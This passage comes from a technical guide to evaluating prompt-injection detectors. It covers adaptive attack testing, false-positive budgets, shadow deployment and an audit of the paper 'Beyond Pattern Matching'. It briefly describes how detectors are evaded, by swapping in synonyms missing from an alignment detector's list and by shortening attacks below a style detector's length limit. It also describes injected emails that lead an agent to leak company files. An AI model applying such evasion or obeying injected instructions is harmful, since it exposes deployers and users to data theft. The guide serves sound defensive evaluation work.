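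Each position is right for some products. Attackers can test attacks on a downloadable detector without anyone noticing, so it is realistic to assume many attempts. For a private agent with unusual tools, 200 undetected tries are much less likely. But attackers can spread their attempts over many victims, and Anthropic's card gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. Repeated attempts also get noticed only if someone reads the alarms, and most alarms are false when attacks are rare. Reporting the ASR at several attempt counts mostly resolves the disagreement, because readers can choose the count that suits their system.

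Cost is harder to solve. It limited He and colleagues to 40 adaptive cases, and few developers can pay for a competition with 500 people. But showing that a defence is weak takes much less effort than supporting a claim that it is strong, because a few verified successful attacks are enough. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to spend some time attacking their own defence by hand, since they know it best, and to make it easy for others to attack it too.

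Testers can also save money by reusing an attacker instead of training it again. Gray Swan trained the Shade attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones. But a reused attacker can miss weaknesses that only the new model has.

Adaptive results are also hard to compare. A skilled team will get a higher ASR than an unskilled one against the same defence, so a developer who tests with a weak attacker gets a misleadingly low ASR. The 2.6% for Progent and the 96% for MetaSecAlign come from such different attackers that readers can learn little about the two defences by comparing them. Small settings also matter, and Gray Swan found that some runs in earlier Anthropic cards were labelled as having extended thinking off when it was on.

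Fixed attacks remain better than adaptive ones for comparing models or checking that an update hasn't broken anything, as long as someone refreshes them. But they don't show that a defence will hold against attackers who adapt to it. To compare two defences with adaptive attacks, a developer should give the same attacker the same budget for each and let it adapt to each separately.

A filter that a determined attacker can beat may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated attacks. In Anthropic's coding test, Shade broke Opus 5 in 27 scenarios without the detector and 11 with it. Shade had trained on earlier models, though, so an attacker that trained against the current detector might succeed in more than 11.

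Developers often justify layers by multiplying their failure rates. If a detector misses 10% of attacks and a separate check on actions misses 10%, only 1% should get past both. This assumes that the misses are unrelated, but an adaptive attacker looks for attacks that beat both layers. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined. Layers that examine different things, such as incoming text and outgoing actions, should be harder to beat together than two detectors with similar training data. To measure what a filter adds, the tester can let the attacker adapt separately to the system with and without the filter, then compare success rates at the same number of attempts.

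## Judging whether an evaluation supports deployment

"Ready for production" describes a detector in a particular application. Nobody can test the claim until the deployer has written down four things:

1. the highest false positive rate (FPR) it will accept on its own traffic
2. the highest attack success rate (ASR) it will accept from a stated attacker with a stated number of attempts
3. the delay and computing cost it will accept for each check
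4. what an attacker gains when an attack gets through

An ASR limit of zero would rule out every deployment, because developers can contain prompt injection but not eliminate it. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, so the evaluation's stated attacker should be able to write a persuasive email in plain English as well as a Base64 string.

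Limits on delay and false alarms can matter more than the detection rate. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber runs on requests to its customer-facing agents and on their replies. Users wait for both checks, so the team required 90% of calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. Of the five open models they compared, Qwen2.5-3B was the fastest, with a median of 81 milliseconds, but it approved only 49–67% of legitimate requests. The model they chose took 95 milliseconds and approved 99–100%. It also let through 15% of a set of generic attacks, more than any of the other four, so ranking the models on that set alone would have put it last.

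General language models are slower. In OpenAI's documentation for its guardrails software, GPT-5 took a median of 4.0 seconds per check of an agent's actions and caught 99.8% of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate. GPT-4.1 nano took 1.2 seconds but caught none at that false positive rate. An agent that makes 20 checks in a row would wait about 80 seconds for GPT-5.

### A chatbot and an email agent

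Suppose a company puts the same detector in front of two products. One is a public chatbot that receives a million messages a day and has no tools. The other is an assistant for 400 employees that reads 20,000 incoming emails a day, searches company files and can send email.

At a 0.1% FPR, the detector wrongly refuses 1,000 chatbot messages a day, and those users can only try again. It also wrongly holds back 20 emails a day, which employees can release with a click. The company might accept a 1% FPR on email, since each employee would then release one message every two days on average.

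A missed attack on the chatbot usually gets the attacker an odd or embarrassing reply, or perhaps the system prompt. A missed attack on the email assistant is far more dangerous. The NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. With the email assistant's tools, an attacker could read company files and send them anywhere. If 1% of attacks succeed, someone who sends one email to each of the 400 employees can expect about four successes, and losing a single confidential file may do serious harm.

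A better detector is only one way to lower that risk. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe each attack as an untrusted source, such as an email, paired with a dangerous "sink", such as a network connection or a shell. The company could require an employee's approval before the assistant writes to an outside address, which would block the most direct way for data to leave. If the remaining risk is too high, the system may not be a good use for a language model, according to NCSC advice quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

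The chatbot's evaluation also stops being valid if the company gives the chatbot a tool that opens web pages or issues refunds, even if the detector hasn't changed.

### Running the detector without blocking

The last stage before launch is a shadow deployment, in which the deployer runs the detector on live traffic and records its verdicts but doesn't act on them. This tests the detector on the kind of inputs it will receive after launch, without false alarms affecting users. The system still needs its existing protections during this stage because the new detector isn't blocking attacks.

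A shadow run can find errors that a small test misses. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for poor output from an AI agent. The monitor raised no false alarms on four harmless test cases, but with so few cases its true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 53%. On its first live run, a rule against repetitive text wrongly flagged a star-rating field shared by about ten content sources. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor raised no flags in the next 26 days.

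Simulated traffic is weaker evidence than real traffic. *BACGUARD* (2026), a paper on a guard that enforces access permissions, reports that the guard blocked none of 1,732 benign requests, and correctly gives 0.22% as the upper limit on the rate of such blocks. But a program generated those requests, so the limit applies only to simulated users.

Public data can also give the wrong refusal rate for production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks that seek help with weapons. One version, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, refused 0.038% of production traffic. The final version ran in shadow mode for a month from December 1, 2025, and flagged 0.05% of traffic. That figure includes any real attacks, so at most 0.05% of traffic was wrongly flagged.

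#### Labelling a sample

Someone has to read the flagged inputs, but this doesn't take long when the flag rate is low. If an application receives 10,000 inputs a day and the detector flags 0.1% of them, it will flag about 300 of 300,000 inputs in a month. At a minute each, one person can read them in five hours. If nearly all are false alarms, the FPR is between about 0.09% and 0.11%.

A deployer can check whether a flag was right only if it keeps the prompt text. Cloudflare's *Log mode versus production mode* recommends starting in a mode that stores encrypted prompts with the detection results, using them to choose thresholds, and only then writing rules that block. Cloudflare's normal production mode stores the scores without the prompts, so nobody can check its flags later. Stored prompts may contain private information. Uber's team redacts or minimises what it keeps and deletes it after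 a set period.

Automatic labels need care when the target FPR is low. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, which describes how Cisco releases its detectors, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) warn that labelling errors on benign data must be rarer than the target FPR. If an automatic labeller wrongly calls 0.5% of those 300,000 inputs attacks, it creates about 1,500 bad labels, five times the number of flags. Uber has a stronger model judge each sampled interaction without seeing the filter's decision. People then check the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree.

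Missed attacks are much harder to count, because a random sample of passed inputs will probably contain none. Methods such as the one in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) make better use of a limited number of labels by choosing which items to label. Suppose 2,000 passed inputs scored just below the threshold, and the tester labels 400 of them and finds four attacks. Each labelled item stands for five, so the estimate is 20 attacks in that group. The tester also labels 600 of the remaining 297,700 and finds none, but the zero-failure formula still allows for up to about 1,500 attacks there. Biswas found that detectors often give missed attacks very low scores, so many would be in this larger group. A shadow run therefore measures false alarms well but gives a poor estimate of the detection rate, which has to come from test attacks,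 including harmless ones planted in the deployer's own test accounts.

#### Setting the threshold and starting to block

The deployer chooses the threshold on one part of the labelled traffic and confirms the FPR on another part. Before each release, Cisco staff compare the new and old versions' FPR, detection rate and overall flag rate. Cisco then moves customers to the new version gradually and keeps the old one running so that they can switch back. Uber also applies a new policy to limited traffic before full use, and a person has to approve it.

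Attackers get no response from the detector in shadow mode, so they have no reason to adapt to it until blocking begins. The first weeks of blocking therefore deserve close attention.

Pal and colleagues report that in production, Uber's filter wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate interactions and wrongly allows less than 2% of those it should block, but they don't give the sample sizes. Their threat model excludes indirect injection, so "production-grade" in their title covers malicious users typing into a customer-service agent and would not cover the email assistant.

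#### Retesting

Traffic, attackers and the protected model all change after launch. According to SecurityBrief UK, the NCSC recommends repeating tests with realistic hostile prompts as systems change. A workable schedule is to label a fresh sample every month and rerun the full attack tests after any change to the model, tools, data sources or threshold. A jump in the flag rate justifies an extra check, but Pal and colleagues point out that the flag rate isn't an error rate. The jump could come from more attacks, or from a new product that customers describe in unfamiliar words.

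### Auditing *Beyond Pattern Matching*

Readers can ask similar questions of a published evaluation. Thamilvendhan Munirathinam, an independent researcher who develops the open-source detector prompt-shield, published *Beyond Pattern Matching* in April 2026. The figures here come from the July revision.

Munirathinam proposes seven detection techniques borrowed from other fields and compares two of them on six datasets:

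- **The style detector** looks for a change of author, as a forensic linguist might. It divides a text into overlapping windows of 50 tokens and measures nine features in each, such as sentence length and the share of capital letters. It flags the text if neighbouring windows differ too much, and ignores anything under 100 tokens.
- **The alignment detector** adapts a method that biologists use to match genetic sequences. It compares the input with 187 stored attack phrases, adds points for identical words and listed synonyms, and deducts points for mismatches and gaps.

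Munirathinam ran prompt-shield's 26 older rule-based detectors alone, with each of the two new detectors, and with both. The table shows the older detectors alone and with both new ones, and gives two-sided 95% Wilson intervals for the combined version.

| Dataset | Attacks caught, rules | Attacks caught, with both | Interval | Benign flagged, rules | Benign flagged, with both | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
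| deepset | 1 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 14–35% | 0 of 56 | 0 of 56 | 0–6.4% |
| NotInject | – | – | – | 3 of 339 | 13 of 339 | 2.3–6.4% |
| LLMail-Inject sample | 978 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 | 97–99% | – | – | – |
| AgentHarm | 44 of 176 | 44 of 176 | 19–32% | 56 of 176 | 56 of 176 | 25–39% |
| AgentDojo tasks | 17 of 35 | 18 of 35 | 36–67% | 11 of 97 | 14 of 97 | 9–23% |
| Synthetic documents | 24 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 89–100% | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0–7.1% |

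A third technique lowers the threshold for a source that keeps scoring just below it. Munirathinam tested this with a scripted sequence of eleven inputs, which shows that the code works but does not measure how often it would penalise an honest user.

#### What Munirathinam claims

The main claim is that the alignment detector raises F1 on the deepset data from 0.033 to 0.378 without adding false alarms there. The counts support this, but they also show that the improved system misses 46 of the 60 attacks.

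*Self-learning prompt injection detection engine for LLM applications*, prompt-shield's own project page, headlines an F1 of 96.0%, with 92.3% of attacks caught and no false positives, on "54 real-world 2025-2026 attacks". Those percentages are consistent with a 54-item test set of 39 attacks, 36 of them caught, and 15 benign inputs. With only 15 benign inputs, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 20%. The runner-up, deepset's classifier, caught 34 of the 39 attacks, two fewer than prompt-shield. Further down, the same page reports that prompt-shield caught 36.7% of the attacks in the deepset test.

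#### How much the synthetic result can bear

The perfect score on the synthetic set resembles the announced score of 40 out of 40. The score's interval of 89–100% assumes 30 independent attacks, but Munirathinam made them by putting five styles of injection into six kinds of document. If only the five styles are counted as independent, the lower limit is 57%.

Munirathinam also built the set knowing what the detectors measure, and lists this as a weakness. To check its effect, Munirathinam generated 50 more business documents from templates and put injections in 30 of them, worded in the same calm tone as the surrounding text. The style detector alone caught none of the 30 and flagged two of the 20 clean documents. The rules combined with both new detectors caught 22 (56–86%) and also flagged two clean documents (3–30%). This combination caught every attempt to steal data, change the model's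 role or misuse a tool, but only one of six attempts to extract the system prompt.

Munirathinam contrasts the style detector's score of zero with a perfect score "in isolation" on the earlier set. But the published results for that set combine the detector with the rules, which alone caught 24 of the 30. The fair comparison is between the combined systems, which went from catching 30 of 30 to 22 of 30.

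In a much larger test in the same paper, prompt-shield caught 63% of 8,276 attacks from three outside benchmarks. Munirathinam switched off the new detectors and the project's trained classifier for that test, so the narrow interval applies only to the older rules.

#### Whether the benign items are hard

The synthetic benign documents use the same templates as the attacks, which is good practice, but they contain nothing that resembles an attack. Many of the injections were in capitals, and capitalisation is one of the features the style detector measures, so a harmless memo with a safety notice in capitals would have been a better test. In the later set, the style detector flagged two of the four clean wiki pages because a switch from a bulleted list to prose looked like a change of author.

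NotInject is the most useful benign set here. The alignment detector increased false alarms on it from three to 13. Munirathinam attributes this to phrases such as "show me the instructions" for a chemistry demonstration, which score points for both "show" and "instructions". The false-alarm rate was higher on AgentHarm's benign requests, at 32%. But AgentHarm measures whether agents agree to harmful tasks, so its 176 "attacks" aren't injections and the detection rate on them has little meaning.

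#### Which baselines Munirathinam ran

Adding each new detector to the same rules is a proper ablation. Munirathinam didn't rerun any outside detector for the paper and lists that as unfinished work. The project page has results for several outside detectors on two of the same datasets, so a reader can make part of the comparison.

| Detector | deepset attacks caught (of 60) | NotInject sentences flagged (of 339) |
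|---|---|---|
| prompt-shield, older rules | 1 | 3 |
| prompt-shield, rules and alignment | 14 | 13 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 8 | 15 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 22 | 147 |
| deepset's classifier | 59 | 242 |

The alignment detector compares well with Prompt Guard 2, which has a similar number of false alarms, although a gap of six attacks in 60 could be chance. Neither source reports detection at matched false-positive rates for the other two detectors. deepset's classifier also has an advantage on the deepset data because its developers trained it on the other part of that dataset. Neither source includes a perplexity filter or a language-model judge.

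#### Attack success and adaptation

Munirathinam never sent the attacks to a language model, so the paper has no whole-system ASR. Even the AgentDojo row comes from scanning the text of 132 task descriptions, without running an agent. The paper reports an "attack-success-rate reduction" of 95 percentage points, but this figure is a fall in detection, which would mean a higher ASR.

That figure comes from a small test against an attacker who has read the alignment detector's code. Munirathinam took 20 attacks, 19 of which the detector caught, and replaced the words on the detector's synonym list with synonyms not on the list. The detector then caught none. In a similar test of the style detector, shortening 20 attacks to fewer than 100 tokens reduced the number caught from 20 to none.

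The full product, with 34 detectors and the trained classifier switched on, caught all 20 of the shortened attacks. Munirathinam treats this as partial support for combining detectors. But the attacks were adapted only to the style detector's length limit, and most still contained phrases that other detectors recognise. Without the trained classifier, the product caught 14. In the next version, Munirathinam plans to test an attacker who targets every detector at once.

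The paper gives no time per input. The speed claimed on the project page is 555 scans a second, against 10 to 15 for the trained classifiers listed there as competitors. A product that ran a similar classifier on every input could hardly be that fast, so the 555 figure is probably for the rules alone. If so, the claimed speed and the detection of all 20 attacks come from different configurations.

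Much of this audit is possible only because Munirathinam published the counts, the code and the experiments that went badly. The paper supports the claim that adding the alignment detector to a list of rules catches some additional attacks but also causes some false alarms. It doesn't include the measurements someone would need to decide whether to deploy the detector.

### A reporting template

Unless stated otherwise, the entries in this one-page template are for the rules with both new detectors. A dash means the paper gives no figure. Only a deployer could fill in the rows about live traffic, but a developer could supply ASR, delay and detection at a fixed FPR.

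| Item to report | Entry for *Beyond Pattern Matching* |
|---|---|
| Version and parts switched on | Revision of July 2026; 26 rule-based detectors, style detector and alignment detector; trained classifier off |
| Application and type of traffic | – |
| Consequence of a missed attack | – |
| Highest FPR and ASR accepted | – |
| Rule for counting a detection | Product blocks or flags the input, or its risk score is at least 0.5 |
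| Data used to choose the threshold | – |
| Attacks caught, developer's own set | 30 of 30 (89–100%), from five styles of injection |
| Attacks caught, later set in a calmer tone | 22 of 30 (56–86%) |
| Attacks caught, public set (deepset) | 14 of 60 (14–35%) |
| Ordinary benign inputs flagged | Synthetic: 0 of 50 (0–7.1%); deepset: 0 of 56 (0–6.4%) |
| Hard benign inputs flagged (NotInject) | 13 of 339 (2.3–6.4%) |
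| Benign inputs flagged, deployer's traffic | – |
| Detection rate at a fixed FPR | – |
| Baselines on the same items | Older rules alone: 1 of 60 on deepset, 24 of 30 on synthetic set; outside detectors: – |
| ASR without and with the defence | – |
| Utility without and with the defence | – |
| Adaptive attacker's knowledge and effort | Read the code; 20 attacks per detector, rewritten once |
| Detection before and after adaptation | Alignment alone: 19 of 20, then 0 of 20; style alone: 20 of 20, then 0 of 20; attacker adapting to all parts: – |
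| Delay and cost per input | – |
| Shadow run: length, inputs, labelled sample | – |
| Date or trigger for the next test | – |
| Faults the developer discloses | Synthetic set built with knowledge of the detectors; more false alarms on NotInject; small samples; outside detectors not rerun |
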